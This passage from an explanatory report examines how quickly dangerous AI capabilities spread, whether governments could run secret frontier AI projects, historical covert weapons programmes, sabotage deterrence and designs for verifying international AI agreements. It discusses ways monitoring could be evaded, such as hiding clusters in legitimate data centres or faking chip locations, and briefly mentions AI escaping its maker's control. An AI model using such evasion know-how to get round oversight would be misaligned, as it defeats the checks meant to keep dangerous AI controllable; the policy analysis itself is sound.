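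Followers also lack skills that nobody writes down. Mertens and colleagues found that, even within the same company, models in the top tenth for efficiency turned compute into performance at least 41 times as well as those in the bottom tenth. Some of that spread must be deliberate, since companies build some models for special purposes, but it also suggests that even experienced teams can't reliably repeat their best work. Mertens and colleagues also estimate that companies' private techniques contributed about as much to the falling compute requirement as methods that the whole field shares. Followers still have to learn by doing, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Z.ai use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

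All of this should delay a sect or a criminal gang by years. It is less reassuring about a government or a large company, which can afford a 10,000-chip site and experienced staff. Most of the known methods work well at that scale.

### Are followers too late to do harm?

An ability may no longer be very dangerous by the time a follower gains it. If defenders have had stronger systems for a year, they may have found and repaired the weaknesses that the follower's system could exploit.

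This has some force in cybersecurity, but finding a weakness first doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. A report from October 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, describes how GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, used security fixes for the Firefox browser to create working attacks. The developers had already published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

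The wait would be much longer in biology, because a vaccine takes months or years to reach people. A head start helps against an AI system that escapes its maker's control only if the defenders control a stronger one.

### Has scrutiny slowed the spread?

Leading companies have become more careful about what they give away, but mostly to protect their lead. Google initially showed users the reasoning steps of its Gemini models but later hid them, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Other companies have changed position in opposite directions. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but later reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed, while Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

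The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. General progress had raised the score by nearly sixty points from its predecessor's 33%, and the removal reversed less than ten of them. People who have the weights can also train the model further, and Moonshot can't stop them.

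China's government proposed a broader restriction on 16 October, when it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. However, the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and provides for simpler licences for open-source exports. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft came out.

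The exemption is sensible, since a published file cannot be recalled by requiring an export licence. But it means the controls would apply mainly to unpublished methods, and their effect on open weights would depend on how readily officials granted the simpler licences.

Public accusations of distillation have achieved little so far. The practice isn't illegal, and the companies the agencies named in September face no obvious penalty at home. Lambert thinks stopping it completely would be almost impossible while developers sell access to their best models. Developers could limit sales to vetted customers, but Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview for only nine weeks before selling a similar model to the public.

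### How long does a danger stay confined?

Suppose a company today finishes a model that could do serious harm, and training it took 100,000 H100 equivalents. At first, only companies and governments with very large sites can build such a model. Outsiders can find those sites, though they may not be able to deter the owners.

If another developer publishes the weights of an equally able model, the confinement ends for everyone at once, in perhaps five to nineteen months. If no capable developer does so, it lasts as long as the hardware requirement stays high. If that requirement shrinks by a factor of two to six each year, then after 1.3 to 3.3 years a well-funded project with first-rate methods could train such a model at a site that satellites might miss. A group limited to 1,000 H100e would have to wait 2.6 to 6.6 years, and probably longer if it lacked experienced staff or if the newest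 methods worked poorly at that scale.

Much of this time has already passed for an ability that needed less hardware at the start. A government that wants to train a model like most of this year's Claude releases, at a site that satellites might miss, mainly lacks the methods, and it could get those from a single recruit or a single theft.

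## Would scrutiny stop a government?

A government can remove most of the penalties that would deter a company, since it controls the regulators, the secrecy laws and the budget. Its citizens therefore have little chance of stopping a secret AI project that its leaders want. Foreign intelligence services have a better chance of finding one, but their governments may respond by starting secret projects of their own.

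### What do leaders stand to gain and lose?

A government might want dangerous AI for military advantage, or because it fears that a rival will get it first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, suggested another motive in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He said superintelligence would help its owner win domestic political struggles too, whereas nobody seriously worries that a president could use nuclear weapons to become a dictator. A leader with that aim would want to hide the project from the legislature and the courts as well as foreign rivals.

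Suspecting a rival can raise a state's expected gain (G) from building in secret, even if the rival is innocent. Suppose success is worth 10 to the state if its rival is holding back, and 20 if the rival is secretly building, because success then also averts a defeat. If the state sees a 50% chance that the rival is building, it expects to gain 15 from success. If it would lose 5 on discovery, its suspicion raises the break-even probability of discovery from 67% to 75%, so deterring it takes more monitoring.

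Leaders who order a secret project may lose little if it fails. Vipin Narang, a political scientist who has studied how states pursue nuclear weapons, says they often calculate that "they'll lose the program but not the regime", according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. Sanctions mostly hurt ordinary citizens, much as shareholders bear most of the cost when a company falsifies its accounts. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi did lose power after American military action. But Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme by 2003, and Gaddafi had given up Libya's more than seven years before he fell. Other leaders may have concluded that giving up a programme would not protect them.

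### Could a company and its government keep a secret together?

Kokotajlo described how this might happen in his 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project. The leaders of a company close to artificial general intelligence would want to keep quiet for fear of a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. They could guard against a shutdown by telling the president early, since a president who already knew would treat any whistleblower as a traitor.

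The White House could also help tighten the project's security. Kokotajlo thinks no other part of the government could shut the project down without the president's approval. The president would lack the expertise to judge whether the system was safe, and would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak. A few dozen people would end up checking whether the AI was trustworthy.

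Under American law, a leaker would be more likely to face charges under the Espionage Act than for treason, which the Constitution defines narrowly. Prison would still be a far greater threat than losing a job, and California's whistleblower law could not protect someone who revealed federal secrets. If 50 people know about the project and each has a 0.5% chance of talking in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is 22%. If the fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of a leak falls to 5%.

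Past cooperation between technology companies and governments has been harder to keep secret than this. In 2018 journalists revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, under Project Maven, and developing a censored search engine for China, called Dragonfly. Thousands of employees protested against Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. It later abandoned Dragonfly too. Kokotajlo expects an AI project to stay secret more easily because AI could replace many of the people who might object. But a company and its government can also fall out, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did in early 2026, and a new president may not want to protect a predecessor's secret.

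The essay concedes that some kinds of training might be impossible to hide, for example if a system had to learn from millions of conversations with customers. Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. He thinks the Chinese government will probably learn what American companies are doing, as Stalin learned about the Manhattan Project. If so, secrecy would mainly hide the project from the American public and from scientists who might notice a dangerous mistake.

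### How did earlier secret programmes come to light?

Governments have hidden very large weapons programmes for years, including some that broke treaties they had signed. Routine inspections did not expose any of the programmes in this table.

| Programme | Hidden | Scale | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons (Biopreparat) | 1973–1989 | About 30,000 staff at its peak, at dozens of sites | A senior scientist who defected |
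| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 1981–1991 | Several thousand staff | Defeat in war, then intrusive inspections and a defector |
| Syrian reactor | About 2001–2007 | One reactor | Photographs that Israeli intelligence obtained |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2000–2002 | Room for about 50,000 centrifuges | An exiled opposition group |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow | About 2006–2009 | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges | Western intelligence agencies |

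The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the next year it set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to develop weapons that the treaty banned. The treaty had no inspectors. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible.

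In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while in Paris. If an average of 10,000 people had known enough to expose the programme over its first 16 years, one defection would mean a rate of about 6 per million people per year. That is close to Grimes's lowest estimate and about 800 times lower than 0.5%. Leaving the Soviet Union was hard, and leakers had no free press at home to contact.

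Britain and the United States kept what Pasechnik told them secret and pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private. Their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and Boris Yeltsin banned the work in April 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States later in 1992, wrote that he had long believed the Americans had a secret programme of their own, until he toured American sites in December 1991. The United States had announced in 1969 that it was renouncing biological weapons, but the people running the Soviet programme had not believed it.

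Iraq responded to Israel's bombing of its Osirak reactor in June 1981 by expanding its nuclear programme and secretly developing ways to enrich uranium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre, but they checked only what Iraq had declared, and some of the secret work took place elsewhere on the site. Allison and Herzog (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the inspection system largely missed the programme until 1991. After Iraq lost the Gulf War that year, a United Nations resolution let inspectors search undeclared sites. When inspectors found documents on bomb design in September, Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days to try to get the documents back.

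Observers can find a building without knowing its purpose. American analysts had noticed the Syrian reactor building by 2005 but could not tell what it was. In 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside, and Israeli jets destroyed the reactor that September. Narang says Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had come "within weeks of the finish line".

Iran's sites were exposed much earlier in their construction, but exposure did not end the programme. After the opposition group exposed Natanz in August 2002, Iran negotiated, suspended enrichment, resumed it and built Fordow. A 2015 agreement limited the programme until the United States withdrew in 2018. That year Israeli agents stole Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse. The IAEA later found traces of uranium at several places Iran had never declared, including some linked to work that had ended in the early 2000s.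 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and Fordow in June 2025, nearly 23 years after the first exposure.

### How often did hiding work?

Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) has the most systematic count of countries that sought nuclear weapons. According to MIT, it identifies 29 that took steps towards a weapon, 19 that tried to build one and 10 that succeeded. According to Switzer's (2024) review of the book, of the 10 states that tried to build one in secret, only South Africa succeeded.

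This is a poor record for secrecy, but ten cases are too few to establish a precise rate. If they were a random sample, the true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. The count also omits any state that hid a programme and abandoned it without anyone finding out. Even South Africa was noticed. A Soviet satellite spotted its test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977, and foreign pressure stopped a planned test. The country went on to build six bombs, dismantled them and revealed the programme in 1993. It succeeded because it finished before anyone stopped it, even though the United States already suspected what it was doing.

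States that did not need to hide succeeded much more often. If each state belongs to only one group, Narang's figures imply that all nine other countries that tried to build a bomb succeeded. Six of them, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, were "sprinters", which the Arms Control Association's *Seeking the Bomb* describes as too large or advanced for others to stop by military or economic means. The other three, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, had a powerful ally that tolerated their programmes.

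Switzer thinks Narang's theory of which strategy a state will choose is less rigorous than it looks. The first factor in the theory is whether a state faces a serious threat, but such a threat is usually why the state wants a bomb. This criticism does not affect the count of which states succeeded.

In AI, the United States and China resemble the sprinters. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an American national project could gather the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips and perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, 3,000 times the threshold in California's law. Such a project would be too large to hide, but a government powerful enough to run it might not need secrecy. Secrecy would matter more to a weaker state, or to a great power that had signed a treaty and wanted the other side to keep complying.

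### Why might AI be easier to hide than a bomb?

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on the production of enriched uranium and plutonium because it is the most visible stage of building a weapon. Allison and Herzog explain that production needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions, while a state can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, since few factories make them and a frontier project needs many of them. But enriched uranium has few civilian uses, whereas companies also use these chips to answer customers' questions. Trained model weights are hard to detect because they fit on a few portable drives and emit nothing.

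A government could also put a secret project inside a legitimate data centre. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, found that at least 88 of 856 organisations involved in China's AI data centre expansion had ties to the military or defence industry, or were under sanctions. Because military contractors also have ordinary uses for AI, these ties don't mean the organisations were hiding anything, and it would be hard to infer a data centre's purpose from its ownership.

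AI projects may also take less time than nuclear ones, which would make the nuclear record less reassuring. Early nuclear weapons projects took about seven years on average, and the few that succeeded after 1970 took about seventeen. If a secret programme has a 90% chance of exposure before completion, in line with Narang's count, a constant discovery rate would be about 0.33 per year for a seven-year project or 0.14 for a seventeen-year one. At these rates, a two-year AI project would have only a 48% or 24% chance of exposure.

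These figures are rough, because some of the nuclear projects failed for technical or political reasons, and AI might leave clues that a nuclear programme does not. Analysts also have far better satellites for watching AI sites than they had for watching Iraq in the 1980s.

Nuclear inspectors have also had decades to learn from their failures. The discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA broader access in countries that accept it. Allison and Herzog expect techniques that help states build nuclear weapons to improve steadily, because companies develop them for other purposes. They expect detection to improve in jumps, after crises. AI has no international inspectorate, and if a crisis led governments to create one, that crisis might be the disaster inspectors were meant to prevent.

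Human sources exposed the Soviet programme, and *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that they will become more important. According to the article, AI will make technical spying cheap while flooding analysts with disinformation. But the article warns that security services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents. If AI also shrinks the staff of a secret project, spies will have fewer people to recruit.

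### How much computing power could a state hide?

The fullest estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down and inspect each other's data centres. A supplement on covert projects estimates how much computing power China could keep out of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. It assumes China starts diverting chips a year in advance and both governments act competently. The 80% interval for that hidden share is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power.

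In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, which makes that interval 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is about 1.5 million, without accounting for the chance that someone detects the project. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000.

A project of that size would progress slowly because AI research uses so much computing power. In the scenario, AI research and development uses about half of the world's stock, or 100 million H100e, which is 200 times what the secret project has. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group expects a hidden project to need "north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI ever faster. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo similarly argued that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

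This estimate depends on verification that doesn't yet exist. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology for monitoring the declared data centres would take one or two years to prepare. Both governments would also have to control the supply of new chips and trace nearly all the old ones. Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects and still call their estimate very uncertain. They consider hidden projects much more dangerous if the deal begins after AI is doing most AI research, since the cheats would then start with AIs that are very capable researchers.

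Smuggling is one test of whether scrutiny would stop a government. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken about 3% of the world's computing power into China by the end of 2025. Even the low end of its range, about 1.3%, is close to the top of the range for a hidden project under Plan A. If the smuggled share stayed at 3% until 2029, it would be 6 million H100e, four times the supplement's median.

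However, many of the chips that evaded the American export ban are probably in ordinary data centres that China would have to declare under the deal. The stock of chips is also growing so fast that all those smuggled by the end of 2025 would make up only about 0.3% of the 2029 total, and many may have worn out by then. So smuggling doesn't refute the estimate, but it shows that the estimate depends heavily on both governments controlling chips far better than they do now.

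The spread of better methods is a more serious problem. Suppose that an intelligence explosion would take the 100 million H100e that open projects use for research in the scenario. A secret project with 500,000 would then need methods 200 times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and every improvement reaches the secret project, the wait in years is

t = ln 200 / ln g.

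The table also shows the wait for a project with 1.5 million H100e, which needs a 67-fold improvement.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Wait with 500,000 H100e | Wait with 1.5 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 3.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 times | 4.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 2 times | 7.6 years | 6.1 years |
| 1.5 times | 13 years | 10 years |

This calculation is far simpler than the group's own model, but it shows that a delay of more than ten years requires either slow progress in methods or little leakage. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for recent years, the smaller project would need only about three years. Plan A is therefore designed to slow the discovery of new methods and let AI improve mainly through more chips at inspected sites. But it also requires companies to publish almost everything about how they train their models, and the people running a secret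 project could read it. Gundlach and colleagues found that many gains appear only at large scale, but this would do little to keep a secret project from benefiting, because a project with 500,000 H100e is already large.

A project that could not start an intelligence explosion for a decade might do serious harm sooner. With 500,000 H100e, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six days. If it had good methods, it could train a specialised model for cyberattacks or weapons research many times a year.

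### Could rivals deter a project by threatening sabotage?

A government that has little to fear from its own public might still be deterred by a rival state. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence would sabotage the project rather than accept domination or risk the rival losing control of the AI. If every state expects this, none can gain by racing ahead.

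The sabotage could start with covert interference in a training run. If that failed, the attacker could use cyberattacks to disrupt the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think large AI projects are so vulnerable that MAIM already describes the relationship between the great powers. A data centre is easy to damage, and the company that runs it is fairly easy to spy on.

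*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also judges that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated the leading American AI laboratories, and that other powers probably have too. It warns that American data centres rely on Chinese components, many of which could be used for surveillance or sabotage. If this is right, China would probably learn about a secret American project. The United States might find it harder to learn about a Chinese one, since China controls its press and has fewer foreign researchers.

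The main criticism of MAIM is that it depends on the rival discovering the project in time. MIRI's researchers argued in 2025 that MAIM's proposed trigger, AI that improves itself with little human help, might come too late for a rival to respond. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals could miss or misread signs of progress. They might not see a breakthrough in methods, or might mistake a huge new data centre that serves only ordinary customers for a superintelligence project.

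Response time makes this harder. Suppose that a project takes T years, and that a rival who discovers it needs w years to confirm the finding, decide what to do and act. The chance of discovering it early enough is then

p = 1 − e^(−r(T − w)).

If spies make a useful discovery about once a year on average (r = 1) and the response takes six months, a two-year project has a 78% chance of being stopped. For a one-year project, the chance falls to 39%, and a six-month project always finishes before it can be stopped. A state that would gain 10 from success and lose 5 from sabotage would be deterred from the two-year project but not from the shorter ones.

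Attacks and sabotage have had mixed results against nuclear programmes. Israel's attack on Syria ended the country's reactor project, but its attack on Iraq led to a larger and more secret programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. None of these countries had nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first nuclear test in 1964, but the United States never did, and it would surely be more cautious about bombing a nuclear-armed China today.

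An attack must also come before the developer copies the finished model elsewhere, because destroying the data centre does not destroy the copies. A state that expects sabotage even if it holds back has no reason to do so. A false alarm could also lead a state to attack an ordinary data centre and start a war.

Better information would reduce both problems, so supporters of sabotage deterrence also favour inspections. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the plan includes a version of MAIM, the threat of "mutually assured compute destruction" if the deal collapses. Both sides would by then know where nearly all the data centres were. Without such a deal, the threat would be least reliable against a small, fast project that nobody had found.

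### What is known about classified AI work?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (May 2026) reported that American intelligence agencies were short of AI chips for their classified networks. The agencies could get computing power on systems the public uses, but former officials warned that this might expose secrets. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a secret funding package to buy chips and infrastructure for agencies including the NSA and CIA. The entry says the government had approved the money, but the newspaper's account suggests approval was still pending. Either way, the newspaper expected a significant delay before the chips reached the classified networks.

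At the price per gigawatt used earlier, $9 billion would buy about 240,000 H100e, enough for 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. But the agencies seem to have wanted the chips mainly to run AI on secret material, and the shortage had left them relying on models from Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted. If an agency had secretly been ahead of the companies, it presumably would not have needed a blacklisted supplier.

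The White House declined to discuss the shortage and complained about leaks to reporters. The secret funding became public anyway, which suggests that the United States would struggle to hide a large classified AI programme from the press. The agencies could more easily hide what they do with the chips.

Public records also show some of what China's military buys. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* analysed thousands of AI-related procurement documents that China's armed forces had published over three years. The armed forces were buying advanced American chips, as well as AI models that Chinese developers had trained on American chips or distilled from American models. These purchases fit the C4ADS finding that restricted chips were reaching institutions with defence ties. But a government is unlikely to advertise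 its most sensitive work in a public tender, so the documents provide little evidence about whether China is training a classified frontier model.

Outsiders don't even agree on how many chips China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls this an unanswered question and tries to estimate the total in two ways, by adding up the chips China could have acquired and by working out how many its AI models would need. Without a reliable total, nobody can tell whether a few hundred thousand H100e are missing from it.

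No public evidence shows that either government is secretly training a frontier model of its own. That is only modestly reassuring, since the Soviet Union hid much of Biopreparat for 16 years. But both governments currently depend heavily on commercial developers, so a secret project is more likely to begin inside a well-known company, at a data centre that satellites have already photographed, than at a hidden site.

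## What would have to be added to scrutiny?

Someone who finds an unexplained data centre today can publish photographs of it, but the owner usually has no duty to explain it. Verification, meaning checks that let one party confirm that another is keeping a rule, would add a duty to declare, a right to inspect and an agreed response to a breach.

The duty to declare would probably do the most to expose secret projects. If owners must register every large cluster of AI chips, an unregistered cluster is a breach, and investigators don't have to work out what it is training. A right to inspect raises the chance of discovery (p) and lets honest owners clear their names. An agreed response raises the amount builders lose if they are discovered (L) and shortens the time between discovering a project and stopping it.

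### How would the main designs find undeclared projects?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study led by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work is what its owner claims, that it follows the rules, that declared chips are doing nothing else, and that no hidden clusters exist. A cheat will target the easiest check to beat, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of cheating at declared sites but only 30% of hidden clusters, a sensible cheat would build a hidden cluster and face a 30% chance of discovery.

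The study proposes six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Ideally, each layer could handle all four checks alone, but a sensor in one building reveals nothing about an undeclared one. The technical layers help with hidden sites mainly if inspectors track every chip from the factory, or if manufacturers lock chips to block forbidden work anywhere. Engineers have not yet made such locks secure against a determined government. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies are available now, but their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

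In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can split training across many small sites with little loss and that methods improve quickly. They concluded that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Their plan needs monitoring hardware in data centres and a shared facility, secured by both sides, that can check confidential data without revealing it to either. Satellites and spies would provide the broader picture of a rival's chips and power supply.

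Five years may be too long. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, a model that takes 100,000 H100e today would take about 400 after five years. By the time the system is ready, the projects it was designed to catch might be too small to find.

MIRI's researchers propose starting sooner by relying on people instead of unfinished technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Within 120 days, governments would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it into a monitored facility. A cluster at that limit would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so clusters too small to require registration could not quickly exceed the training limit. Inspectors and cameras would watch the chips, and any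 they could not monitor would stay off.

This is the most complete design against undeclared projects because it combines chip registers, factory monitoring, surprise inspections and protection for informants. It is also by far the most demanding, and its designers acknowledge that there is no political will for it.

### How could inspectors reach the people who know?

Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, lists 28 ways to verify a ban on frontier AI research. Eight target covert projects: whistleblower programmes, spying on known high-risk groups, searching for unknown ones, interviews, international search warrants, public orders from leaders to comply, lie detection and sting operations. Most of these are ways to find people and paperwork rather than chips, because research can need so few chips that nobody could reliably find them all. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence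 gathering to work best.

American intelligence agencies use polygraphs on their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. Stings seem more promising, since a researcher who receives a secret job offer could not tell whether it came from a real project or the police. That would make recruitment harder even if the police ran only a few stings.

Scher models rewards on the American securities regulator's scheme, which pays informants a share of the penalties it collects. A secret government project has no company to fine, so other governments would have to fund the reward. MIRI's draft treaty offers informants and their families asylum, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and treats retaliation as a breach of the treaty. It makes cash payments optional, because governments may see them as bribes to betray one's country.

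Even so, rewards could be good value. If each of 200 people on a project had a 0.05% chance of talking in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be 9.5%. Offers of money and asylum that made each person ten times as likely to talk would raise it to 63%. Nobody knows whether rewards would have so large an effect, and generous ones would also attract false reports.

A ban could also slow the spread of methods that make hidden projects easier. Scher speculates that criminalising frontier research would leave only 1–10% of the former effort, but this depends on whether people believe that governments will enforce the ban. The hardware needed for a given ability has recently fallen sixfold a year, a rate at which a tenfold drop takes 1.3 years. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, the same drop would take about 13 years with 10% of the effort and more than a century with 1%.

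MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well as chips. But the calculation assumes that humans do the research. The threat of prison does not deter an AI system, and Scher warns that once AI can do most of this work, a secret project will no longer need experts, only computing power.

### Why track chips from the factory?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Developers can spread training over many buildings, but the chips all come from very few factories. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies make most of the memory that AI chips need.

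Under the draft treaty, monitoring would begin at these factories and continue until each chip reached a registered site. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving a chip, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Inspectors would count a broken chip as working until they had certified its destruction. A smuggled chip would therefore be listed in the register but unaccounted for, even before anyone knew where it had gone.

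Chips could also help confirm their location by answering signals from several servers. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. However, MIRI warns that a skilled attacker could extract the secret key a chip uses to identify itself and then fake the location. Inspectors who visit and count the chips avoid this problem, but their governments need permission to send them.

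Factory monitoring does not cover chips already sold. The draft treaty treats these chips as a problem even though they will be a small share of the world's total within a few years, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips and not on their share. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e can train the same model whether the world has 20 million or 200 million. Old chips do wear out, so a hidden stock should shrink if its owner can't replace them.

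China's growing chip industry is a bigger problem for the plan. Monitors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones, so export controls by America and its allies would not be enough on their own.

### Who would act on a detection, and how fast?

Under MIRI's draft treaty, an accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, an executive council can order a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. If the council decided at once, the process would take about six days.

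The table shows how much training a hidden site could do, running at the 40% of top speed assumed earlier.

| Size of hidden site | Time to reach the treaty's limit (10²⁴) | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 H100e | 7 hours | 29 days |

Six days is therefore too slow to stop a site of 10,000 H100e from exceeding the limit, though a run at the limit would use only about a quarter of the compute that DeepSeek-R1 took. Six days is fast enough to interrupt most runs of 10²⁶ operations, provided somebody discovers them early. Suppose again that spies make a useful discovery about once a year on average. Without any improvement in detection, cutting the response time from six months to six days raises the chance of stopping a one-year project from 39% to 63%, and of stopping a six-month project from zero to 38%.

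Daley (2026) likewise argues in *Proving the Negative* that if monitors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Daley, an AI researcher at Canada's Western University, wants monitoring during training and penalties agreed in advance, starting with closer inspection or a loss of market access.

The draft treaty's weakest point is its council. The United States and China are the first members, and a challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no member has ever requested one.

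If the council is deadlocked, the draft lets a government act alone on credible evidence. The government should try diplomacy and sanctions first, with cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres as last resorts. The council reviews any such attack afterwards, and members promise not to retaliate if it was justified. A nuclear power whose data centre has been bombed might not keep that promise. Enforcement between the two great powers would therefore still depend on threats of sabotage, although both sides would have much better information than they have now.

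Much of the evidence will be ambiguous. Suppose that one of 1,000 suspicious buildings in a country hides a project, and that an initial check flags 90% of buildings that hide projects and 5% of those that don't. Inspectors would have about 51 flagged buildings, at most one of which hides the project. The draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If inspectors chose 20 of the flagged buildings at random, they would have about a 35% chance of finding the project that year.

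This is why an agreement needs responses milder than sanctions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking for clarification, then investigating the site, demanding more intrusive monitoring there, pausing its chips and finally imposing partial penalties. To help decide whether a government was behind a company's violation, it also proposes requiring cloud companies and governments to report breaches they could reasonably be expected to notice. A failure to report would suggest complicity.

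### Would inspections reveal too much?

Governments may refuse inspections even when they intend to comply. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit in war. Daley applies this argument to AI. One cluster may serve a company's customers, its secret research and the armed forces, so an inspector who checks a training run might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power.

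Better monitoring can make the problem worse. Analysts with powerful AI could infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records of chip use. The laboratory's government would then release less data, its rival would become more suspicious and demand more access, and the fear of spying would grow. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and that year's test-ban treaty did not cover underground tests.

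Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected country can check exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have tested ways to limit leaks from monitoring on six narrow tasks, but not across a whole system under attack by a hostile government. These safeguards also could not limit what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

Nuclear arms control offers some encouragement. Washington and Moscow told each other where they kept their nuclear missiles and later carried out hundreds of inspections under the START I treaty. Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), concludes that, given some preparation, most foreseeable problems in verifying rules on very large training runs resemble ones that nuclear inspectors have already handled. It recommends setting up an incomplete system early and making it easy to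 improve. But a missile silo is easier to inspect than a data centre because its purpose is obvious and it serves no civilian customers.

### What would it cost researchers and everyone else?

A research ban would require governments to watch scientists as well as machines. The draft treaty puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and quotes an industry executive who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge budget to build a frontier model. Inspectors could interview such people and keep track of their jobs. Scher's list also includes monitoring software on work computers, reviews before publication, and secure offices where researchers can't take their phones.

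Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these powers to suppress political opponents or legitimate science. The ban would also be broad, covering more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI and better AI chips, both of which have many harmless uses.

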